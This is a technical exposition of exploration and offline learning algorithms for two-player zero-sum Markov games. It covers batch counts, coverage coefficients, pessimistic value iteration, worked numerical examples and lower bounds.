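The algorithm uses on the order of H + log log K batches, and its regret, which counts only the learner's exploitability, is at most about √(H³S²ABK). Any policy that survives the last stage is robust to within ε after about H³S²AB/ε² episodes, S times as many as for Nash-VI. Such a policy is an ordinary one, so there is no mixture to store.

No algorithm whose regret grows as √K could use far fewer batches. Qiao and Wang extend a lower bound that Zhang and colleagues proved for one player to two-player games. It implies that any such algorithm needs at least about H/log_A K + log log K batches. A combination lock with H digits and A choices for each illustrates the first term. K random attempts are enough to find the next log_A K digits, but the learner cannot use those digits until the next batch. With five actions and a million episodes, that is about nine digits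 per batch.

The data requirement is much larger than the 1/ε² formula implies, because the formula omits the error from the absorbing state. Crude exploration in the second stage lasts only about K^(3/4) episodes, so that error is about H⁵S³A²B²/K^(3/4). With H = S = 10, A = B = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 × 10⁸ episodes, but reducing the omitted error to 0.1 takes about 5 × 10¹⁵. The regret bound has the same problem, and its proof assumes K is at least H¹⁴S⁸A⁶B⁶, or about 10³⁰ here.

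The other obstacle is computation, because the algorithm has to go through the remaining policies explicitly, and a game of this size has 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies for the learner alone. For one-step games, Qiao and Wang give an efficient version that adds B linear constraints to the set of candidates at each elimination. Zhang and colleagues' one-player algorithm is efficient in longer problems too, but Qiao and Wang leave the general two-player case open.

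### Exploring first and planning afterwards

The simplest schedule switches once, from exploring to playing a fixed policy computed from the data. VI-explore, which Bai and Jin proposed alongside VI-ULCB, works this way. For each state, it sets an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 for everything else. It treats the two players as a single player with AB actions, so any good one-player algorithm learns to reach the state as often as possible. It then collects data with the policies it finds.

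VI-explore then solves the estimated game by Shapley's method. With enough data, the estimated value of every pair of policies is within ε/2 of its true value, so the solution's duality gap is at most ε. Each table in this calculation is zero-sum, so VI-explore avoids the hard equilibrium problem that VI-ULCB must solve. VI-explore needs about H⁵S²AB/ε² + H⁷S⁴AB/ε episodes.

Its regret grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps. The exponent comes from balancing the length of exploration against the error that remains afterwards. Exploring for n episodes costs up to H per episode, and the policy chosen at the end still falls short by about √(C/n), where C depends on the size of the game:

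regret ≤ H·n + K·√(C/n)

More exploration raises the first term and lowers the second. If n is proportional to K^(2/3), both terms grow as K^(2/3), and any other power of K makes one of them grow faster. With a million episodes, and ignoring H and C, exploring for 10,000 episodes gives a total of 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000. Exploring for 1,000 gives about 33,000, and exploring for 100,000 gives about 103,000.

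In a one-step game, where exploring just means trying every pair of actions, adding batches lowers the exponent of K in the regret. Balancing three batches in the same way gives K^(4/7), four give K^(8/15), and the exponent approaches 1/2 as the number of batches grows. If the goal is only a robust policy at the end, exploring first does not worsen the dependence on ε, which is still 1/ε².

Although VI-explore has only one switch in outline, in longer games its exploration stage runs a one-player algorithm that may change policy after every episode. Qiao and Wang count up to about H⁷S⁴AB/ε changes in the worst case. Their own explore-first method uses crude exploration followed by fine exploration, with no elimination, and needs only H + 2 batches.

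### Exploring without rewards

VI-explore ignores the game's real rewards during exploration, so the same data can serve several games that share transition probabilities. VI-Zero, by Liu and colleagues, does this with less data. It resembles Nash-VI with all rewards set to zero, so its upper estimates contain only uncertainty margins, summed over the remaining steps. It recomputes these estimates before every episode, and both players then choose the pair of actions with the largest estimate, which leads them to where the transitions are least certain. At the end, it keeps the transition estimates from the episode with the smallest total uncertainty at the starting state. Any method that solves a known game can then use them to produce a policy for each set of rewards.

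VI-Zero needs about H⁴SAB·log N/ε² episodes to handle N sets of rewards. The logarithm also contains the size of the game and the length of play, so in the example above, going from one set of rewards to a thousand takes only about 23% more data. Nash-VI would have to collect new data for each set. For a single set, VI-Zero needs H times as many episodes as Nash-VI, because it explores without the rewards and so can't use Nash-VI's variance-based margins. It also has no regret bound, since it explores without regard to winning.

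Liu and colleagues prove that any method that ignores rewards while collecting data needs at least about H²SAB/ε² episodes, so its episode count cannot scale with A + B instead of AB, as V-learning's does.

The table gives the number of episodes needed for a duality gap or exploitability of 0.1, again with H = S = 10 and A = B = 5, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Policies used to collect data | Episodes | Example |
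|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-VI | one per episode | H³SAB/ε² + H³S²AB/ε | 5 × 10⁷ |
| VI-Zero | one per episode | H⁴SAB/ε² + H³S²AB/ε | 2.8 × 10⁸ |
| VI-explore | up to H⁷S⁴AB/ε | H⁵S²AB/ε² + H⁷S⁴AB/ε | 2.5 × 10¹³ |
| Qiao and Wang, exploring first | H + 2 | H³S²AB/ε² + H⁵S³A²B²/ε | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| Qiao and Wang, elimination | about 2H + 2 log log K | H³S²AB/ε² + (H⁵S³A²B²/ε)^(4/3) | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

Elimination is therefore worth its extra data only to someone who also wants to limit losses during play. The huge second terms may partly reflect the current algorithms rather than the problem. For one player, Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, cut a similar term from H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε to H⁴S²A/ε, or from 6 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10⁷ at these sizes. But their method updates its policy throughout the first part of exploration, so it does not reduce the number of batches.

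### Known and unknown coverage

Once exploration ends, the learner has a fixed dataset, and Ridel and Cohen plan from it pessimistically, as one would with recorded play. But a designed dataset has known coverage. In the example, if the mixture meets the HSAB limit, the sum of ratios is at most 2,500 for every pair of policies, ignoring transitions that are rare under every policy. Before it plays the final batch, the learner therefore knows roughly how accurate its estimates will be.

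An inherited dataset has no such limit. If the opponent in the recorded games always played b2, the ratio for b1 is infinite and would stay infinite with a million more records from the same source. A single batch of 400 rounds with every pair of actions equally likely would give about 100 observations of each pair. In their review *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) describe exploration with a few policy changes as a middle ground between online and offline learning. A learner who cannot run even one such batch has to work out from the records which situations they cover.

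## Checking whether a fixed dataset is enough

A dataset that omits some situations can still produce a robust policy, depending on which ones are missing. Cui and Du's 2022 paper identified the situations that matter in a two-player zero-sum game.

### Three levels of coverage

A dataset covers a pair of policies if every combination of step, state and actions that the pair can produce has some chance of appearing in the data. Cui and Du compare three conditions, each stricter than the one above it in the table. The third column lists the action pairs each condition requires in the small game from the first section, whose equilibrium is (a1, b1). The last column gives the number required in a one-step game with ten actions per player and an equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

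| Condition | What the dataset must cover | Small game | Ten actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single strategy | One equilibrium pair (μ*, ν*) | (a1, b1) | 1 |
| Unilateral | Everything reachable when one player deviates from that pair and the other keeps to it | (a1, b1), (a1, b2), (a2, b1) | 19 |
| Uniform | Every combination | All four | 100 |

In a one-step game, the unilateral condition requires the dataset to cover the equilibrium's row and column in the reward table. In longer games, the dataset must also cover the states that play can reach when one player deviates from the equilibrium. If the data comes only from two players following equilibrium policies, an opponent's bad opening move can lead to states missing from the data, and the learner still has to know how well its own policy does there.

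Coverage only says whether a combination can appear. The unilateral concentrability coefficient, C*, also measures how often it does. For a given step, state and pair of actions, let d(μ, ν) be the probability that the policies μ and ν produce that combination, and let d_data be its probability in the dataset. Then:

C* = min over equilibria (μ*, ν*) of max over μ, ν and all combinations of { d(μ*, ν)/d_data, d(μ, ν*)/d_data }

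In the small game, a deviating player can produce any pair in the equilibrium's row or column with certainty, so the numerator is 1. C* is 4 if the records are spread evenly over all four pairs, and 3 if they are spread evenly over the three required pairs. If (a2, b1) makes up 1% of the records, C* is at least 100, and if it never appears, C* is infinite. Because the formula takes the minimum over equilibria, the dataset needs to cover the row and column of only one equilibrium.

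With one player, it is enough for the data to cover an optimal policy, as the first section showed with the pessimistic learner. That learner ranks actions by their own rewards, but pairs of actions in a game cannot be ranked this way. A pair is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own action, which depends on rewards in other cells of the table.

Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, give an example with three actions per player and rewards between −1 and 1. The dataset contains only the action pairs (a2, b2) and (a3, b3), which both have reward 0. The equilibrium is (a2, b2) in one game consistent with these data and (a3, b3) in another, so the data cover the equilibrium in both. Yet any pair of policies has a duality gap of at least 1 in at least one of the two games.

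### One missing action pair

Cui and Du prove the stronger result that a learner can fail even when the dataset is missing only one action pair. Their proof uses the small game and a second game that differs from it in one entry.

| | Game 1, b1 | Game 1, b2 | Game 2, b1 | Game 2, b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

In game 2, a2 gives a higher reward than a1 whichever action the opponent takes, and the opponent's best response to a2 is b2. The equilibrium is therefore (a2, b2), with a value of 0.75 instead of 0.25.

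The dataset contains (a1, b1), (a1, b2) and (a2, b2) equally often and never contains (a2, b1). Both games produce the same records, however large the dataset is, so an algorithm that learns from them must return the same policy, or the same probability distribution over policies, in either game.

Suppose the learner plays a1 with probability p. Its exploitability in game 1 is 0.25(1 − p). In game 2 it is 0.25p for p up to one half, then grows faster because the opponent switches from b2 to b1.

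| Learner's policy | Exploitability in game 1 | Exploitability in game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always a1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a1 and a2 equally often | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Always a2 | 0.25 | 0 |

The best hedge plays both actions equally and falls 0.125 short in either game. The opponent's problem is symmetric, so its best hedge also falls 0.125 short, and the duality gap is 0.25. For any pair of policies, the gaps in the two games add up to at least 0.5, so no pair has a gap below 0.25 in both.

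In self-play, the learner could tell the two games apart by playing (a2, b1) once, because the reward is 0 in one game and 1 in the other.

The hedge is the right choice only if the goal is to minimise the largest possible shortfall. A pessimistic learner fills the gap with 0 and always plays a1, which guarantees a reward of 0.25 in both games but leaves it 0.5 short in game 2. The hedge guarantees only 0.125, because game 1 might be the real one.

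In the conference version, *When are Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games Solvable?*, Cui and Du extend the example to any number of actions. The learner's extra actions give it 0 against b1 and b2, and the opponent's extra actions give the learner 1 against a1 and a2, so neither player wants to use them. With ten actions each, the dataset covers 35 action pairs, but every algorithm still fails because one needed pair is missing. The example also works in turn-based games.

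### What the learner's own policy needs

The unilateral condition requires the dataset to cover the learner's equilibrium policy μ* paired with every opponent policy, and the opponent's equilibrium policy ν* paired with every learner policy. Learning a robust policy for the learner alone requires only the coverage of μ*.

This follows from Cui and Du's proof, which bounds each player's exploitability separately. Let μ be the policy the pessimistic learner returns, ν the opponent policy that does best in the pessimistic version of the game, and Low that version's value. The argument has three steps:

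1. With high probability the pessimistic version understates every reward, so the true worst-case value of μ is at least Low. The exploitability of μ is then at most V* − Low.
2. The policy μ* earns at least V* against anyone, including ν, so V* is at most V(μ*, ν).
3. In the pessimistic version, no learner policy earns more than Low against ν, and that includes μ*. The exploitability is therefore at most the difference between what μ* earns against ν in the true game and in the pessimistic one, which is at most twice the margins that this pair of policies meets along the way.

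The bound depends only on data for μ* against ν. Nobody knows in advance which ν the calculation will produce, so the condition requires data for μ* against every ν.

Applied to the two games, the same dataset covers a different half in each:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | (a1, b1) | (a2, b2) |
| Needed for the learner's policy | (a1, b1) and (a1, b2), both recorded | (a2, b1) and (a2, b2), one missing |
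| Needed for the opponent's policy | (a1, b1) and (a2, b1), one missing | (a1, b2) and (a2, b2), both recorded |

The pessimistic learner returns a1 in both games. In game 1 the one-sided condition holds, and a1 is the robust policy. In game 2 the condition fails, and a1 guarantees 0.5 less than the robust policy. The learner cannot tell from the records whether a1 is robust. The second half of the condition helps the learner find the opponent's policy and also lets it confirm that its own policy is robust. Row a1 shows that a1 guarantees 0.25, but only column b1 can show that no policy guarantees more.

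The one-sided condition is also the natural extension of the one-player result. If the opponent has a single action, covering μ* against every opponent policy means only covering the optimal policy. The full unilateral condition requires much more in that case. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) points out that it becomes uniform coverage once the second player's policy is fixed, because its other half then requires covering everything the learner could do.

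Hidden information changes which policies the data must cover. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies one-step games such as auctions, where each player has a private type, for example how much it values the item. The dataset records both types, but each player will see only its own when it acts.

For every K of at least 3, Liu, Chen and colleagues construct a game with K types per player in which the coefficient is 4K when types are private and 4K² when both players see everything. If the data are collected differently, the coefficient can instead be larger when types are private. The two coefficients are equal for any fixed reference policy, so they differ only because the equilibrium changes when players know less. A dataset that suits the fully visible game may therefore be a poor one for the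 game with private types.

### How large C* has to be

Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, note that C* is at least the larger of A and B, so it cannot be small when players have many actions. This follows from the starting state of an episode, where the opponent can play any action b with certainty. Against μ*, this produces the pair (a, b) with probability μ*(a), so the dataset's probability for that pair must be at least μ*(a)/C*. Summed over a, these minimums come to 1/C* for each b, and so to B/C* over all b. Probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, so C* is at least B. Swapping the players shows that it is also at least A.

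The matching game from the first section reaches this limit. In equilibrium, both players choose each action with equal probability, and a dataset spread evenly over the action pairs gives a C* of 2. When neither player randomises in equilibrium, the dataset must cover A + B − 1 different action pairs, so C* is at least that large. With 100 actions each, C* is at least 199, and a dataset of uniformly random play gives 10,000.

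Yan and colleagues replace C* with a clipped coefficient, which caps the numerators d(μ, ν) at 1/(S(A + B)). They use the discounted form of the game, where d(μ, ν) is a discounted share of time.

With S = 10 and A = B = 5, the limit is 1%. If a deviation spends 20% of its time on a combination that makes up 0.5% of the dataset, that combination contributes a ratio of 40 to C* but only 2 to the clipped coefficient. The limit is justified because an error in estimating a combination matters in proportion to the share of time spent there, and these shares add up to 1, so a fixed minimum of data on each frequently visited combination is enough to keep the total error small.

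The clipped coefficient is never larger than C*. It can be as small as 2AB/(S(A + B)), which is 0.5 in this example, where C* is at least 5. If a combination is missing from the dataset, the clipped coefficient is still infinite because its denominator is zero.

### Features in place of counts

In very large games, most combinations never appear in the data, so a learner has to infer their rewards from similar ones. Zhong and colleagues study games in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. Relative uncertainty is their counterpart to C*.

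Each combination has a feature vector φ. The matrix Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the combinations recorded at a given step, plus the identity matrix. The uncertainty about a combination is √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is small if the records contain many similar feature vectors. Relative uncertainty is the largest total of this uncertainty over an episode that either player can cause by deviating from an equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, relative uncertainty uses the one for which this largest total is smallest.

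If every combination has its own feature, the relative uncertainty depends only on how often combinations appear in the dataset. In one of the games with three actions per player, it is 1/√(1 + n), where n is the smallest count among the five action pairs in the equilibrium's row and column. If the rarest of these pairs has 99 records, the relative uncertainty is 0.1, regardless of the counts for the four pairs outside that row and column. Zhong and colleagues prove that a low relative uncertainty is enough to learn an approximate equilibrium. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error much below the relative uncertainty in every game.

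Features can fill a gap in the data, but only if the linear assumption is right. Suppose we assume that each reward is the sum of a number for the learner's action and a number for the opponent's action. The three recorded pairs in Cui and Du's dataset then determine the fourth pair's reward, 0.75 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.5. With that value, a2 looks like the robust action. But in game 1 the true reward is 0, so a2 has the lowest possible worst-case value.

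### Checks when the equilibrium is unknown

Computing C* requires knowing the equilibrium the learner is trying to find. Chen and Zhang (2026) call this circular in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, and their companion paper, *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026), describes the condition as practically unverifiable in general-sum games. In these games, one player's gain need not be the other's loss, and there can be many equilibria that are hard to compute.

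One solution is to measure coverage around a known reference policy for each player. If the reference policies generated the data, and the players chose independently in a one-step game, the coverage coefficient is one over the probability of the rarest action by either player. For example, if the opponent played b1 in 5% of the games, the coefficient is at least 20, which can be estimated from the records.

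However, the condition supports a different goal, an equilibrium of a game that penalises moving away from the reference. For two players, Chen and Zhang's error bound also contains the factor e^(2/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. A weaker penalty brings that equilibrium closer to a robust policy but raises the factor, from about 55 at τ = 0.5 to about 500 million at τ = 0.1.

In a zero-sum game, the circularity is mostly a problem when judging a dataset beforehand. Once the learner has a candidate equilibrium, it can check whether the data cover unilateral deviations from it. Zhong and colleagues show that five of the nine action pairs in their example are enough to confirm that (a2, b2) is an equilibrium, whatever the payoffs of the other four. In game 1, records of (a1, b1), (a1, b2) and (a2, b1) would confirm (a1, b1) in the same way.

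If some of those pairs are missing, the learner can still calculate how much value it might lose as a result, using a certificate like the one in UCSG. It solves the game once with the upper ends of all intervals and once with the lower ends, keeps the policy from the second solution, and takes the difference between the two values. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) also uses optimistic and pessimistic estimates to bound how far each candidate policy is from an equilibrium.

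The table applies this check to game 1. The dataset has no records of one pair and 400 of each of the other three, and all observed averages equal the true means. The last column shows what remains when those three pairs have unlimited records.

| Missing pair | Required by the unilateral condition | Certificate, 400 records each | Certificate, unlimited records |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a1, b1) | yes | 0.659 | 0.6 |
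| (a1, b2) | yes | 0.174 | 0.0625 |
| (a2, b1) | yes | 0.636 | 0.5 |
| (a2, b2) | no | 0.136 | 0 |

If (a2, b2) is missing, the certificate shrinks to zero as the other records accumulate. If (a1, b2) is missing, C* is infinite, but the learner never loses more than 0.0625. It can protect itself against an unknown reward for (a1, b2) by playing a2 a quarter of the time, because a2 does well against b2. This fits Zhang, Bai and Jiang's observation that unilateral coverage is necessary in the worst case but stricter than some games need. Their error bound weighs how well the data cover a deviation against how close that deviation is to a best response.

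Simple counts of joint actions often reveal a problem before anyone solves a game. Separate totals for each player can hide a gap. In Cui and Du's dataset, the learner plays a2 in a third of the records and the opponent plays b1 in a third, so both actions look well represented, but they never occur together.

A pair with a count of zero may be rare, or it may be impossible under the policies that produced the data. If a pair is absent from n independent records, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 0.3% for 1,000 records. If the players sometimes experimented, more games from the same source may eventually include the pair.

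If the opponent in the dataset took the same action every time it reached a state, it may never take its other actions there, rather than just taking them rarely.

The counts also have to come from data that no one has tampered with. Nika and colleagues study datasets in which an adversary has altered a fraction of the records, and they prove that no algorithm can reduce the error below a level proportional to that fraction, however large the dataset is. An adversary can remove a rare situation completely by altering few records. If (a2, b1) makes up 1% of a dataset, rewriting 1% of the records can be enough.

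## Computing a policy from a fixed dataset

Once the dataset covers the right situations, the basic way to compute a policy from it is to run Shapley's backward calculation on a version of the game that understates what the learner can earn. Cui and Du's algorithm, Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration (PNVI), solves two such versions, one for each player.

### One backward pass for each player

The dataset contains n episodes. PNVI splits them at random into H equal parts and uses one part for each step of the game. Within the part for a given step, it counts how often each combination of state and actions occurs and estimates the transition probabilities. A combination with no records gets a reward of 0 and equal probabilities for all next states. Each combination also gets a penalty that depends on its number of records m:

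penalty = 4H·√(ln(HSAB/δ)/m)

Here δ is the allowed failure probability, and m counts as 1 if there are no records. The algorithm then works backwards from the last step:

1. The lower Q of a combination is its reward plus the average lower value of the next state, minus the penalty, or 0 if that is negative.
2. The upper Q is the reward plus the average upper value of the next state, plus the penalty, or the number of steps left if that is smaller.
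3. At each state, PNVI solves the zero-sum matrix game made of the lower Qs, whose value becomes the state's lower value. It does the same separately with the upper Qs.

PNVI outputs the learner's policy from the lower game and the opponent's policy from the upper game. Adding the penalty in the upper game is pessimistic for the opponent, who wants low rewards. Optimistic self-play uses the same kind of bounds, but the learner plans from the upper table. Each of PNVI's tables is an ordinary zero-sum game, so a linear program can solve it.

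### The dataset with one pair missing

For the previous section's dataset that never contains (a2, b1), the lower table has a 0 for the missing pair and the upper table has a 1. With unlimited records of the other three pairs, their penalties vanish. The lower table is then game 1, with equilibrium (a1, b1) and value 0.25, and the upper table is game 2, with equilibrium (a2, b2) and value 0.75. PNVI returns a1 for the learner and b2 for the opponent. It guarantees that a1 earns at least 0.25 against any opponent strategy and that no learner strategy earns more than 0.75 against b2.

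The pair (a1, b2) is not an equilibrium of either game. Its duality gap is 0.5 in both, which equals the difference between the two certified values. The discarded policies would have been worse choices. If PNVI had kept b1 from the lower game, a learner in game 2 could have earned 1 against it by playing a2.

With a finite dataset, the penalties widen the certified range. The table uses δ = 0.05 and the same number of records for each of the three pairs.

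| Records per pair | Penalty | a1 guarantees at least | b2 concedes at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.265 | 0 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.084 | 0.166 | 0.834 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.242 | 0.758 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With 1,000 records per pair, the penalty exceeds 0.25 and reduces the lower Q of (a1, b1) to 0. Every learner policy then has a worst case of 0 in the lower table, so the solver may return a2. PNVI reliably identifies a1 only above about 1,120 records per pair, whereas 400 are enough with the narrower Hoeffding intervals of the first section. The constant 4 in the penalty simplifies the proof, but a smaller one would be better in practice.

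In longer games, a gap in the data at a late step affects earlier decisions. Suppose the learner first chooses between two doors, one leading to this small game and the other to a state that always pays 0.3. The lower value of the small game is 0.25, so PNVI picks the other door and guarantees 0.3. This is the right choice in game 1. In game 2 the first door is worth 0.75, so the learner falls 0.45 short because the data lacks one pair, in a state its policy never reaches.

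### How the penalties add up

The main result about PNVI, used in the previous section, is that the learner's exploitability is at most twice the penalties that the equilibrium policy μ* would incur against a particular opponent. The proof must show that this bound holds over several steps of play. Let μ be the policy that PNVI returns and ν the opponent's policy from the lower game.

The lower values never exceed what μ can guarantee in the true game, by backward induction. After the last step both are zero. Suppose the claim holds at the next step. With high probability each penalty is at least as large as the estimation error, so the lower Q of (a, b) is at most the true expected return from playing that pair and then following μ against its best response. The lower value of a state is what μ earns in the lower table against the opponent's best reply there, so a best response in the true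 game cannot push μ below it. Hoeffding's inequality needs the next step's values to be fixed in advance, and splitting the dataset ensures this because those values come from other episodes.

Next, we compare the true value of playing μ* against ν with the lower value. Because μ* does no better than μ against ν in the lower table, the difference between the two values at each state is at most two penalties plus the same difference at the next state. PNVI subtracts one of these penalties, and the other covers the estimation error. Applying this inequality over all H steps gives twice the expected sum of penalties along the path that μ* and ν take together, which is the bound used in the previous section.

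The last part brings in C*. Let d be the probability that μ* and ν reach a given combination, and d_data its probability in the dataset. The part of the data for one step has about n·d_data/H records of it, so its penalty is roughly H·√(H/(n·d_data)). By the definition of C*, d_data is at least d/C*. The combination therefore adds at most about √(d·C*H³/n) to the sum. The probabilities d add up to 1 at each step, so their square roots over all steps add up to at most H√(SAB), which gives:

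exploitability ≤ about √(C*SABH⁵/n)

n ≈ C*SABH⁵/ε² episodes

The square root gives rare combinations a large weight relative to how often they are reached. A combination that the two policies reach 1% of the time counts for 0.1 in this sum, so 100 such combinations together count ten times as much as one that they always reach.

### Variance-based penalties

Splitting the data H ways wastes much of it. With H = 10, each estimate uses only a tenth of the episodes. Cui and Du recover most of this loss in a refined version of PNVI that first divides the data into thirds. It runs the basic algorithm on the first third to get rough reference values, then uses the second to estimate the average reference value of the next state. Because the reference values are already fixed, every step can use the whole second third. The algorithm splits the last third H ways to estimate how much the new values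 differ from the reference values. This difference is small, so it can be estimated accurately from little data.

The refined penalties also depend on the observed variance of the next state's value, like those of Nash-VI. Each of the two changes saves a factor of H:

n ≈ C*SABH³/ε² episodes, once n is at least C*SABH⁴

The burn-in is the smaller of the two numbers when ε is below 1/√H, or about 0.32 for H = 10. It is needed because the saving requires fairly accurate reference values. The algorithm never lets a new lower value fall below its reference value, and the proof uses this to limit the variance.

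The same algorithm needs fewer episodes in two easier settings, and it doesn't have to be adjusted for either. If every combination has probability at least d_min in the dataset, about H³/(d_min·ε²) episodes are enough, after a burn-in of H⁴/d_min. Since C* can be as large as 1/d_min here, the general bound could be SAB times larger, or 250 times larger for S = 10 and A = B = 5. In turn-based games, the algorithm needs C*SH³/ε² episodes after a burn-in of C*SH⁴. These games always have an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, so μ* and ν produce only one pair of actions in each state, and the sum in the proof has HS terms instead of HSAB.

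Both results match lower bounds for one-player problems. Cui and Du did not know whether the factor AB was necessary for games with simultaneous moves.

### Using all the records at once

Yan and colleagues showed that it is not, at least in the discounted form of the game. Their algorithm, VI-LCB-Game, builds one estimated game from all N recorded transitions without splitting them. It starts with lower Qs of 0 and upper Qs of 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible total reward. It then repeats PNVI's kind of update, solving a matrix game at every state, until the values settle. Each round shrinks the remaining error by a factor of γ. With γ = 0.9 and a million transitions, the algorithm runs 153 rounds. It updates the lower and upper values separately, and its output again combines the learner's policy from the lower game with the opponent's policy from the upper one.

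For a combination with m records, the penalty is:

penalty = min{ max{ √(c·L·Var/m), 2c·L/((1 − γ)m) }, 1/(1 − γ) } + 4/N

Here L is ln(N/δ), c is a constant, and Var is the variance of the next state's value under the observed frequencies. When the next state's value hardly varies, the penalty shrinks like 1/m instead of 1/√m. The other term inside the maximum keeps the penalty from being too small when a few records happen to look alike. The cap is the largest total reward a player could lose, and the 4/N term accounts for small rounding errors.

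The maximum also helps the repeated updates settle. Raising the value of one next state raises the average, but it may also raise the variance and therefore the penalty. A higher estimate for the next state could then lower the estimate for the current one, and the updates might never settle. Yan and colleagues prove that, with this formula and γ of at least 1/2, the increase in the average always outweighs any increase in the penalty.

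Without splitting the dataset, the lower values depend on every transition in it, including those recorded from any given state s, but the error bound for those transitions needs values that do not depend on them. Yan and colleagues solve this with a leave-one-out argument. For each state s, they define a modified game in which play never leaves s once it arrives, and every step there gives a fixed reward u. The values of this game do not depend on the transitions recorded from s. If u is set so that staying in s forever is worth exactly the lower value s already had, then every other state keeps its lower value too.

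This u depends on the data, but it lies in an interval of length 1, so the proof establishes the error bound for N evenly spaced values of u and uses the nearest one. Requiring all N bounds to hold at once loosens them only logarithmically in N.

### From AB to A + B

The saving in the number of actions comes from a different comparison in the proof. Cui and Du follow μ* against ν, which may randomise over all B actions, so every pair of actions can appear in the sum. Yan and colleagues follow μ* against the best reply to μ* in the lower table. As in the first section, a player facing a fixed policy has no need to randomise, so this reply can pick a single action in each state. Only SA combinations remain. The same argument for the opponent's policy leaves SB, and together they give:

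N ≈ C_clipped·S(A + B)/((1 − γ)³ε²) transitions

C_clipped is the clipped coefficient from the previous section. The bound holds for every ε up to 1/(1 − γ), with no burn-in. The full error bound has another term, which would require C_clipped·S(A + B)/((1 − γ)²ε) transitions, but this never exceeds the main requirement in that range.

The factor A + B is a smaller advantage than it appears, because its coefficient also depends on the number of actions. The table compares the two bounds for a game with a single state that repeats forever, 100 actions per player, and an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. It shows only the parts that depend on coverage and on the size of the game, leaving out the horizon and ε.

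| Dataset | C*·SAB | C_clipped·S(A + B) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 199 pairs in the equilibrium's row and column, equally often | 2 × 10⁶ | 199 |
| All 10,000 pairs, equally often | 10⁸ | 10⁴ |

The amount of data required grows with A + B if the dataset covers only the action pairs the learner needs, but with AB if the data come from uniformly random play, since most of those records concern other pairs. For a uniformly random dataset, the full-coverage bound of Cui and Du also gives 10⁴, and the VI-LCB-Game guarantee gives the same value without a separate theorem.

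The two papers also count data differently. PNVI's bound counts episodes of H transitions each, so H³ episodes are H⁴ transitions, compared with 1/(1 − γ)³ here. If 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to H, the extra factor of H arises because an episodic game can have different transition probabilities at each of its H steps, and the learner must estimate all of them. Yan and colleagues also assume that every recorded transition is an independent draw, whereas real logs usually contain sequences of play in which each transition starts from the state the previous one reached.

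### The lower bound

Yan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. Given fewer than about C_clipped·S(A + B)/((1 − γ)³ε²·ln(A + B)) transitions, every algorithm has an expected duality gap of at least ε on some game and dataset with that value of C_clipped. This holds when C_clipped is at least 2AB/(S(A + B)), γ is at least 2/3, and ε is not too large.

The proof uses a family of games that differ in a hidden string of bits, one for each action of the player who has more actions. It draws the string at random and calculates how likely an algorithm is to get each bit wrong after seeing the data. The larger action set contains at least half of all A + B actions, which is where the A + B factor comes from. Standard proofs of this kind reduce the problem to telling a few possible answers apart, which is awkward here because a game can have several equilibria and a policy can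 have a small duality gap without being close to a particular one of them.

For discounted games in this range, the offline question is therefore settled up to logarithmic factors, but only for the hardest games. Some one-player problems provably need much less data, for instance when the best action is clearly better than the next best. Yan and colleagues could not prove anything similar for games. An equilibrium that randomises usually spreads its probability over several equally good actions, so there is no obvious gap between best and next best.

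### Penalties on whole strategies

Another way to remove the factor AB is to penalise a whole strategy, meaning the two players' mixtures of actions in a state. Cui and Du do this in an independent 2022 paper, which Yan and colleagues discuss. PNVI and VI-LCB-Game instead penalise each pair of actions separately.

The advantage is that independent errors partly cancel. Suppose each player mixes ten actions equally, and the dataset has 100 records of each of the 100 pairs. Ignoring constants, the penalty on a single pair is 1/√100 = 0.1, and averaging 100 such penalties still gives 0.1. But the estimated payoff of the mixture is an average over all 10,000 records, so its typical error is only 0.01. A bound that holds for every pair of mixtures must be wider by a factor of roughly √(A + B) = √20, or about 4.5. This gives 0.045, which is still less than half the 0.1 penalty.

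This requires C*S(A + B)H⁴/ε² episodes, a factor of H more than the best possible. The approach is computationally tractable in two-player zero-sum games. It extends to games with more players and other payoffs, but is not tractable there. VI-LCB-Game also achieves the A + B dependence, using ordinary penalties on single pairs, so in the two-player case the improvement came as much from a better proof as from a better algorithm.

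### When someone has altered the records

All these penalties account only for errors that arise by chance. If an adversary has changed some of the records, the estimation errors can exceed the penalty.

In the small game, suppose the dataset has 1,200 records, 400 for each of three pairs, and an adversary can rewrite 1% of them. Changing the rewards in 12 records of (a1, b1) from 0 to 1 raises that pair's average by 0.03. With 120,000 records the adversary can rewrite 1,200, and the shift is still 0.03. To stay pessimistic, the learner must add this amount to the penalty. In general, the added penalty is the altered fraction divided by the pair's share of the data, so it is much larger for a rarely recorded pair.

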